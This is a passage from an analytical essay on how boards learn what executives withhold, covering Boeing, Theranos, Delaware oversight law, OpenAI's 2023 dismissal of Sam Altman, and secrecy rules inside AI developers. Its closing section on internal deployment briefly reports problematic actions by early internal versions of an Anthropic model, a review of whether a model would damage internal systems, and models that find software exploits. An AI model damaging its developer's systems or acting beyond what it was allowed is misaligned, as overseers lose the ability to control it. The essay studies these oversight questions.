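Some warnings did reach the board. Avie Tevanian, a former Apple executive who became a director in 2006, asked to see the contracts behind Holmes's sales forecasts. By Carreyrou's account, she told him that lawyers were reviewing them. When he kept asking questions, the chairman told him that Holmes wanted him to leave, and he resigned. In 2008 two executives warned a director that the forecasts were exaggerated. The board decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she talked the directors out of it in a meeting that lasted about two hours.

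The later board had more famous members, including two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and a retired general, James Mattis. Few of them knew much about blood tests. In 2014 Shultz's grandson Tyler, who had worked at the company, told him that its devices were unreliable. Shultz believed Holmes instead. He had heard the warning directly, but he had no independent way to judge who was right. The directors would have found it hard to dismiss Holmes by then even if they had wanted to, because Carreyrou reports that she held more than 99% of the shareholders' votes.

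Mattis testified at Holmes's trial that he had thought Theranos was running its tests on its own devices. Holmes testified that she had believed in the technology and had not meant to deceive anyone. She said the company had kept quiet about its modified commercial machines to protect a trade secret. That is an understandable reason for not telling the machines' manufacturers, but a poor one for not telling directors, who have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

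In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against them. The jurors acquitted her on the patient-related charges that they decided and deadlocked on three other counts. Another jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, on all twelve counts he faced, including those about patients. CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes* gives their prison terms as 135 months for Holmes and 155 for Balwani. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions, the sentences and a $452 million restitution order (Nguyen, 2025, *USA v. Holmes*). It affirmed the convictions again in an amended opinion in December 2025 (Nguyen, 2025, *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes*), and by May 2026 the defence had taken the case to the Supreme Court.

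Neither jury had to decide whether Holmes had deceived her own board. The directors may well have heard much the same claims as the investors, but the evidence for this is testimony such as Mattis's, not the verdicts.

### A missing channel and a false one

Boeing and Theranos may have looked much alike to their directors. At each company, an admired chief executive gave the board good news, and the board had no regular way to hear anything else. But the same remedy would not have worked equally well at both.

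At Boeing, a standing rule could have helped a great deal. In June 2019 Edmund Giambastiani, the director who led the new committee, proposed sending the Safety Review Board's reports to the audit committee and the full board. If this rule had existed in 2016, the directors might have learned from people with no particular wish to hide it how dangerous an MCAS failure could be. They would still have had to notice this information among many other reports and understand it.

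A similar rule at Theranos might only have produced more documents that Holmes had approved. Milgrom and Dye assume that a board can verify what an executive shows it, but the Theranos directors could not. They needed someone independent to test the same patients' blood on a Theranos device and in an ordinary laboratory. This comparison would have been cheap and required no inside knowledge of how the device worked.

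The cases also overlap. Boeing's board lacked a reporting channel, but management also gave it reports that Zurn described as "one-sided at best and false at worst". At Theranos, the division between teams made deception easier because few employees saw enough to contradict Holmes. A director who does not know which problem she has could ask the chief executive and, privately, an engineer or laboratory manager the same question. This would probably have exposed the gap at either company, if the employee had felt safe enough to answer.

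### The duty to maintain a reporting system

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely determine what directors owe them. The modern duty of oversight comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Directors can be liable under it if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they had a system and consciously ignored what it showed. Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Delaware judges call a *Caremark* claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

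*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for risks central to a business. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had followed some food-safety regulations, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had given the board favourable information but had not passed on important warnings. Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a "mission critical" risk at board level and cannot leave that monitoring to management's discretion.

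Zurn found the allegations against Boeing "remarkably similar". She also let the shareholders argue that the Lion Air crash was a warning the directors had ignored. She cited Collins's emails about devoting a meeting to safety as evidence that the directors knew they had fallen short. Her inference may have been fair, but it could make directors more reluctant to write such emails.

The duty gives a board good reason to ask for regular safety reports before anything goes wrong, but it helps much less in deciding what those reports should contain. A board that receives a quarterly safety paper has probably made the effort the law requires, even if the paper omits the one alarming test, because directors who try to monitor a risk and fail are not acting in bad faith. Directors who have never heard of a danger may not know that their reporting system misses it.

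The suits also come after the harm is done. *Marchand* followed three deaths and the Boeing case followed 346, and the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand* only after both MAX crashes. The threat of liability may prompt other boards to act earlier, but it is weaker when insurers pay the settlement, as they did for Boeing's directors. Shareholders sue over the company's losses, not directly over harm to the public. A privately held company may have only a few large shareholders, who may prefer to settle matters quietly.

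These limits are relevant to AI because OpenAI's and Anthropic's main operating companies are both Delaware corporations. A court might well regard dangerous capabilities as mission critical for them. But shareholders would normally need to show that the company had suffered a loss, and a dangerous model could seriously harm other people before the company lost anything.

### Officers who fail to report

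A board that depends on its officers would benefit if the law required them to speak up. Boeing's officers argued that Delaware's duty of oversight did not apply to them, and Zurn did not need to decide the point. In 2023 another judge of the same court ruled that officers do have the duty, in a case where shareholders alleged that McDonald's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Officers must try in good faith to gather information about their own areas, and they must report serious warning signs upward.

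A head of safety at an AI company who learned of an alarming test result would therefore have a legal reason to report it. But reporting it upward can mean telling the chief executive, who may not want the board to know. She might also sincerely think the result wasn't serious enough to report, as Boeing's analysts seem to have thought about MCAS.

Enforcing the duty is also difficult. The claim against an officer belongs to the company, so the board ordinarily decides whether to bring it. Zurn dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to make that decision. Leaving the decision to the board is sensible when directors know the facts, but if an officer has hidden a result from them, they have no reason to sue her.

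Outright deception is easier to condemn. In *Mills v. Macmillan* (1989), the publisher Macmillan was selling itself to the highest bidder. Its chief executive, Edward Evans, secretly told one bidder, the investment firm KKR, about a rival offer from Robert Maxwell. Evans and the company's president, who knew of the tip, said nothing about it when the board met to choose a winner. The Delaware Supreme Court treated their silence as a fraud on the board and blocked the agreement that favoured KKR. It also criticised the directors for supervising the auction poorly.

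The case shows that an officer can deceive a board by staying silent when he has a duty to speak. But the tip came to light through a lawsuit by Maxwell, who had lost the auction and so had a strong reason to investigate. When an officer withholds a safety result, there may be nobody with a similar motive to uncover it. The remedy also suited a sale, because a court can stop one before it is complete. Nobody can undo a plane crash, and the release of an AI model is much harder to undo when users can copy it.

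### A director's right to see the records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also lets directors examine a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their job. If the company refuses, a director can ask the Court of Chancery to order access, and the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. Theranos was a Delaware company, so Tevanian could in principle have gone to court for the contracts he wanted to see. But suing one's own chief executive is a drastic step, and he left the board instead.

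This right is most useful to a director who can name the document she wants. Boeing's shareholders used their own, narrower right under the same section to obtain more than 630,000 pages, but they knew from the crashes what to look for. Any director could have asked for the analysis of MCAS in 2016, but she would have had to know that MCAS existed, or have had the time and expertise to find it among the records of an entire aircraft programme. The right also covers only existing records, so it would not help with a danger that engineers had noticed but not written down.

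In 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, generally limiting it to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Much of the evidence about what Boeing's directors heard came from emails. Shareholders of another company may now have to work out what its board knew largely from papers that management wrote.

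## OpenAI in 2023: what the board said it was not told

Unlike Boeing's directors, who asked few questions until two aircraft had crashed, OpenAI's directors acted before any comparable disaster. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted what he told them, and four days later they agreed to take him back.

At that time one nonprofit board controlled the whole company. Its six members were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman.

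The board said it removed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (OpenAI, 2023). The directors were complaining that he had left them unable to judge his decisions, rather than accusing him of a bad decision or a dangerous product.

The board did not name anything Altman had withheld or misstated, or explain how it had found out. "Not consistently candid" could describe a long series of lies or a habit of forgetting to mention things. Two days later the board referred to Altman's "lack of transparency" in another statement, but again gave no example (quoted in Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*).

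Most of the detail came out much later. Toner gave a long interview in 2024, The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, and several of the people involved testified in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial that spring. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and paid for much of its early work, accused Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying its charitable purpose.

### How the directors found out

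Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had been unhappy with Altman for some time. Field describes a list of complaints that Murati wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that constant panic and changes of priority were causing chaos, and she asked him to bring his concerns directly to her instead of letting her hear them from others. She also wrote that he often told her some team was failing while also saying he didn't know what was going on.

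Murati later gave Sutskever a lot of material, including screenshots and text messages. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering for at least a year whether to propose Altman's removal, but had not thought it feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Adams and Ferreira argue that a chief executive may tell a friendlier board more, but at OpenAI a less friendly board heard more from the executives who worked under Altman.

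In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever confided in Toner. He and the three outside directors then talked secretly for weeks about whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company, according to the New Yorker investigation *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

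Sutskever sent the memo to the three outside directors in a disappearing email. When a lawyer asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he replied that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." The directors had the right to demand records and question staff, but doing so openly would have shown Altman what they were looking into.

Secrecy made it harder to check the memo. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati and that he "fully believed" what she told him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several other employees, but he did not recall discussing this with them afterwards. He had also repeated a claim about why Brockman left an earlier job, but had not asked Brockman about it. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" from the experience.

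The directors relied on more than the memo. Toner testified that Murati had also spoken to the board, and that what she and Sutskever reported added to the directors' existing concerns. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner describing these concerns as "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The incidents differ a good deal in how strong the evidence is and in whom Altman is supposed to have misled.

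### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner from a podcast interview: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. According to the trial log by Verge reporter Lopatto (2026), Toner said it had not surprised her because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." She took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

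Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reasons to help his case. But Toner had given much the same account two years before the trial. It is less clear from Zilis's words whether the directors complained before or after the launch. If they complained beforehand, at least some of them must have known something was coming.

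OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked it to comment on Toner's interview. One fairly innocent explanation for not telling the board is that OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and managers who did not foresee its popularity may have thought it too minor to mention. They also could not have hoped to keep a public launch secret from the board for more than a few days. But the board's job was to make sure that AI benefited humanity, so it would have wanted to ask questions before the launch.

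### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Field lists Altman's ownership stake in the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, among the matters that Altman had allegedly lied about or left out. Directors would want to know about such a stake because a chief executive who controls a fund may have interests in the companies it backs that differ from his employer's.

Altman testified that he had never received any money from the fund and had "temporarily held the gp position" (Lopatto, 2026). The GP, or general partner, is the person or firm that legally controls a fund. Altman said that he was the only member of the executive team without shares in OpenAI, and that giving the position to anyone else would have caused problems.

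This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that he was enriching himself, and it confirms that he held the position. But the complaint was about candour, and he could have held the position for good reasons and still not told the directors. Minutes or a disclosure form from the time would be better evidence of whether he told them than anyone's memory.

### What the board heard about safety reviews

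OpenAI's deployment safety board reviewed risky model releases. It was separate from the board of directors, which relied on it. According to Courthouse News, McCauley testified that Altman once told the directors that three variants of ChatGPT had been through this review when only one had.

If McCauley is right, this would have harmed oversight more than silence would have. Directors who are told that a review is complete have no reason to ask whether it took place, as they might if they had heard nothing. The protections in Milgrom's and Dye's theories would not have helped, any more than they would have at Theranos. McCauley testified under oath and gave a number that someone could check against the safety board's records. Still, this is one person's recollection of a conversation years earlier, and Altman might have misunderstood how far the reviews had got.

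The directors might not have learned much even from an accurate report. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash".

An employee stopped McCauley as she was leaving a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, according to a passage from Farrow and Marantz quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also testified about the episode. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* identifies the model as GPT-4 and calls its deployment one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

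McCauley had no reason to ask about India, so this was a deep secret in Pozen's sense until the employee spoke to her. It is less clear whether anyone was hiding it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, recalled that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored", which suggests that many people inside the company made little of it. Microsoft had released the model, so anyone alleging deliberate concealment would have to show that Altman knew about the missing review when he briefed the directors. Murati complained in 2022 that he often said he didn't know what was going on, which makes it more plausible that he didn't know. But it is also a problem for the board if a chief executive doesn't know that a partner has skipped his company's safety review.

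In a video deposition played at the trial, Murati said Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, citing The New Yorker, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati described a "misalignment" between Altman's account and that of Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department.

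She is a good witness to what Altman told her, because she was under oath and her job gave her reason to remember. Whether his statement was false depends on what Kwon had advised. Sutskever put the incident in his memo under a heading that accused Altman of lying, but he testified that he had not spoken to Kwon. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

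Musk's lawyers went further and claimed that Altman had released the model without any safety review. They asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. He replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That principle seems right, but Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, had no way of knowing whether the assumption was true.

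Altman's alleged statement to Murati, an executive, could also have affected the directors. If she had believed it and nobody else had asked for a review, there would have been no finding about GPT-4 Turbo to pass on to them.

### Disputes over the board itself

Two further complaints concerned the board's membership and power. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said in her 2024 interview that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already talking seriously about dismissing him.

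Sutskever testified that he thought publishing such a paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and that he had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. So Toner did face some real opposition, whatever Altman told other people about it. Her departure would also have removed one of the four directors who later voted against Altman.

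The other complaint was about a private agreement. When Altman became chief executive, he promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. According to Farrow and Marantz, in another passage quoted by Zvi, the directors were alarmed when they later learned of this, because he had in effect given himself a second board. All three men confirmed that the agreement existed, but Altman disputed this account of it and said he had taken the job only because people asked him to. Brockman called the promise informal and "purely altruistic". Even if it was, directors with the sole right to replace the chief executive would have wanted to know about it.

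### Altman's answer

In testimony on 12 May 2026, Altman rejected the descriptions of him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put it to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

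Altman's general denial is hard to weigh against specific allegations, and his explanation of the Startup Fund is more useful than his statement about his character. But the directors gave him little chance to answer in detail before they dismissed him, and they pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception only in a call afterwards. People on that call told Farrow and Marantz that he said, "I can't change my personality." Zvi notes that Altman does not recall this. If he did say it, it could have been an admission or simply exasperation.

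Toner said the directors had taken so long to act because Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" whenever they raised a concern. An honest chief executive would also have an innocent explanation each time, so the explanations prove little. The directors were judging how likely an honest one was to need so many. Farrow and Marantz took a similar view of the memos by Sutskever and others, finding no "smoking gun" in them. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of the incidents were minor, such as offering the same job to two people.

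This kind of argument is stronger when the incidents come from separate witnesses. The incidents in the memo mostly came from Murati, while Toner and McCauley described what had happened to them as directors. The witnesses also have mixed incentives. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI, which might incline them to criticise it. But Sutskever also testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, so he would gain from its success.

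### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors made Murati interim chief executive and seem to have counted on her support. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said. She stood by her criticisms of him but described them as "completely management related". She had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her.

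Her text messages complicate this account. On the Sunday night after the dismissal, she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. So they had explained themselves to her by then, and she either was still not persuaded or thought that the danger to the company mattered more. In the same exchange, she told him she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the board's decision.

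Toner's account is much less sympathetic to Murati. She said Murati would not continue as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati did not see that her own support would have done a lot to legitimise it. Field reports that Toner thought Murati was waiting to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner added that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the board's decision.

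So the staff did not learn that two of their most senior colleagues had supplied much of the case against Altman. Some of what they heard came from his side. McCauley testified that the directors had received reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Within days, more than 750 employees, out of about 800 according to Good Morning America, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire all of them. Murati's signature was the first on the letter.

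Sutskever signed it too, and said at the trial that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition he recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner answering that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. He also called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

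Investors had their own reasons to want Altman back. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Nadella openly supported him. The directors looked for alternatives, appointing Emmett Shear, an outsider, in Murati's place and briefly discussing a merger with Anthropic, which Sutskever opposed. But they could not make employees stay, and if nearly everyone had left for Microsoft, the board would have had formal authority over very little.

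The directors may have explained so little because they wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, or because they feared a lawsuit over claims they had not fully checked. Altman asked Murati in one text whether they were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits" against him. Either concern would have been a decent reason to keep the memo out of the newspapers, but a weaker reason not to prepare Microsoft and the senior staff, in confidence, shortly before the announcement. The secrecy kept Altman from stopping the directors, but it also meant that hardly anyone was ready to defend them once they had acted.

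In this respect OpenAI's directors were in a similar position to Senator Rockefeller, who knew about the surveillance programme but could not tell the colleagues whose votes he needed, although no law stopped the directors from giving examples. But it is far from certain that examples would have saved the dismissal. Many employees admired Altman, and some had shares whose value depended on the company's survival. An argument about how many variants the safety board had reviewed might have seemed a poor reason to risk all that.

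The directors agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review of the dismissal, and in December 2023 they chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to an OpenAI update (2023). WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

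WilmerHale found that the earlier board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised them for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to dismiss him, but this does not mean that the board was wrong to do so, since boards often dismiss chief executives they could have kept. It also found that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the directors' decision and their reasons for it, which means they did believe that he had not been candid with them. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right, and no mention of ChatGPT's launch, the Startup Fund, India or the deployment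 safety board.

According to the summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. This is compatible with the testimony about skipped safety reviews, because directors can believe that a product is safe and still object that they received a false account of how the company had checked it. Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened the board, and Murati described her own concerns as being about management. McCauley did connect the issue to safety. She said the board doubted whether it was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". By her account, the directors worried less about any existing model than about relying on Altman when a more dangerous one arrived.

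Taylor testified at the trial, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When the review ended in March 2024, he told reporters that the dismissal was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", and that the earlier directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). Taylor was not one of those directors, so he knew what Altman had told them only from other people, including WilmerHale. He had also just expressed full confidence in Altman, and a finding against Altman would have been awkward for the board that had kept him on. Still, Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

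OpenAI did not publish a full report, and accounts differ on how much directors who joined later learned about the review's findings. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received an oral briefing on them. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", and some directors said that continuing doubts about the review might require another investigation. An oral briefing would in any case have been a poor substitute for a document, because a new director could not reread it later or compare what she had heard with what a colleague remembered.

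### What the trial decided, and what remains disputed

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors did not rule on the merits. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS reported that Musk said he would appeal.

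The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had been candid with the board. It probably would not have done so even if Musk had sued in time, because he claimed that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. His lawyers used the events of 2023 largely to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI can fairly say that it won the case, but the jury did not find that the former directors were wrong.

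The evidence is fairly strong that OpenAI's directors sometimes learned from other people about important events that Altman should have told them about. The launch of ChatGPT and the release in India are the clearest examples. The evidence that he meant to keep these events from them is much weaker. Both omissions could have happened without any intent to conceal in a company that was growing very quickly, had a partner releasing its models, and had no reliable routine for reporting to its board.

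Poor reporting is less likely to explain the two alleged false statements, one about the three variants of ChatGPT and the other about the legal department's advice on GPT-4 Turbo. If McCauley and Murati remember them correctly, Altman either knew they were false or made them without checking. Each allegation depends mainly on one witness, and Altman denies being dishonest. Dated records from the deployment safety board and the legal department would be much better evidence than memories of what he said. WilmerHale's lawyers may have seen such records among the 30,000 documents they reviewed, but the published summary does not mention them.

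## Need-to-know rules and unreleased models inside AI developers

Since its directors dismissed Altman in 2023, objecting to what he had told them, OpenAI has adopted strict rules about what its employees may tell one another. The Financial Times described these rules in July 2025, citing several people close to the company, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI began improving its security in 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

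### Information tenting

OpenAI lets employees see or discuss a sensitive project only after it has formally read them in, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. This practice is called "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves an internet connection, and it controls office entry with fingerprint scanners, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any particular breach. Some teams were frustrated and found it harder to collaborate, as the Manhattan Project's physicists had under Groves's rules.

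An engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 called it "a very secretive place" in *Reflections on OpenAI* and wrote that he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Staff used several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and the company guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. But he also saw three or four prototypes of the same coding tool in circulation, and when his team needed help with a launch, two engineers joined it the next day. The need-to-know rules therefore probably cover particular projects, not the whole company.

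Anthropic's published practice is more open inside the company. It removed text from the public version of a 2026 report on the risks of its Mythos Preview model if the text could help someone misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic gave the full version to an internal team that looks for faults in such reports, and to its technical employees more broadly. It also promised the full version to some outside reviewers, and said it would ask all the reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. This would make it difficult for an executive to use secrecy to hide an unwelcome finding, because the people checking the report could see what she had removed.

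Conjecture, a smaller AI company, has published its policy on dangerous information, which starts from the principle that every additional person who knows something creates more opportunities for it to spread. The policy also lists oversight as a reason to share information, but only in the sense of making sure that staff are doing useful work. Need-to-know policies tend to treat oversight as something managers do to employees, and a company can easily write one without considering who needs to know enough to check the managers.

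None of these accounts describes a director who could not get into a tent. OpenAI had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, to its board, so at least one director would have understood how such a system works. But it matters whether directors are admitted automatically, because an executive who has to approve each name can keep the board out of a project by doing nothing.

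### The security case

There is good evidence that people are trying to steal from AI developers. In 2024 OpenAI said that a group apparently based in China, which it called SweetSpecter, had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent its staff emails with malicious attachments. If opened, the attachments would have let the group take screenshots and copy data, but OpenAI's existing controls stopped the attempt, according to Fortune (2024). Insiders can also be a threat. McKay cites Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets.

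Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of the company's technology designs from a staff discussion forum. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, relaying The New York Times, reports that OpenAI told its staff and board that April. The company did not tell the public, and reportedly did not tell the FBI either, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*. Executives reasoned that disclosure was unnecessary because the hacker had not reached customers' information. OpenAI kept the breach fairly quiet for more than a year even though its directors knew about it.

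A model's weights, the numbers a developer gets by training it, are the most valuable thing to steal. A thief with a copy could run the model without paying for the training, and could try to remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with an attack. OpenAI says it protects its models with specialised hardware and cryptography, and plans for insider threats as well as outside attacks. These risks justify letting very few people handle the weights, but directors have no use for them. A different problem seems to have hastened the 2025 rules. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek has not commented. Distillation is possible through a public product, so stopping employees from talking about Strawberry would not prevent it.

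Test results can be dangerous in themselves. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Logan Graham, who heads the company's team for testing such dangers, told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). A list of those flaws would be very useful to a criminal until they were fixed. Biology raises a similar concern. Anthropic later released another model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. Detailed answers from a model without those safeguards might help someone make a weapon, even if only testers had asked for them.

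These reasons justify limiting how many people know the details, but not excluding the board. If fifty researchers already have access, adding the five members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would enlarge the group by only a tenth. The committee would also need much less information than the researchers have. For example, a director deciding whether to release Anthropic's Mythos Preview would need to know that it can break into major operating systems, how often it succeeds, and how staff tested it, but not the code for any attack. Anthropic published the general finding, which suggests that it was never too dangerous to share with directors.

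Directors need to see results, even though a security officer could object that they are unusually risky readers. Most are part-time and work on other companies' premises and devices, and a spy would know their names. Some may have business with a competitor. These are reasons to give directors a secure way to read results and to exclude any with a conflict of interest, but not to withhold results from the rest. Directors also need to be able to discuss what they have read and consult a cleared expert who does not report to the chief executive, which Senator Rockefeller could not do.

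Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the same fact can be commercially valuable and essential for judging a risk. For example, the method that made a model much better at hacking might be a developer's best idea of the year, and an outside expert might need to understand it to predict what the next model will do. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Two others said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports. Publication is the hard case because competitors can read what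 is published, whereas a developer can show the same facts to its own directors without revealing anything to a rival.

### Models at work before anyone outside has seen a test

These questions are more urgent when a developer uses a model internally, because the model may be writing the company's software long before any director sees the documents for its release.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from a public release. The public uses a model through an interface that limits what it can do and records what users ask. Employees may be able to change the model's basic instructions or use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also let a model edit code, start training runs or direct other models. Once a model is public, users, journalists and competitors find out what it can do, whether or not the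 developer wants them to. Outsiders get no such evidence about a model that only employees use.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of Mythos Preview's abilities and safety tests, the company made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026. It published the results on 7 April. Early signs of the model's strength had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic deserves credit for the review and for disclosing it. It also disclosed problematic actions by early internal versions, and faults in its own safety processes that it found only after staff had begun using the model. The review evidently could not find everything, and for six weeks the public had no system card with which to judge the risk.

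It is unclear how long Anthropic used a later model, known only as Model 2, before disclosing it. In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that staff used the model "heavily" for coding, data generation and tasks it carries out on its own. Anthropic had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives no start date for this use. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements in its models. It expects to publish such reports every three to six months. That schedule is Anthropic's own policy, and without it the company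 might never have published anything about a model it did not release.

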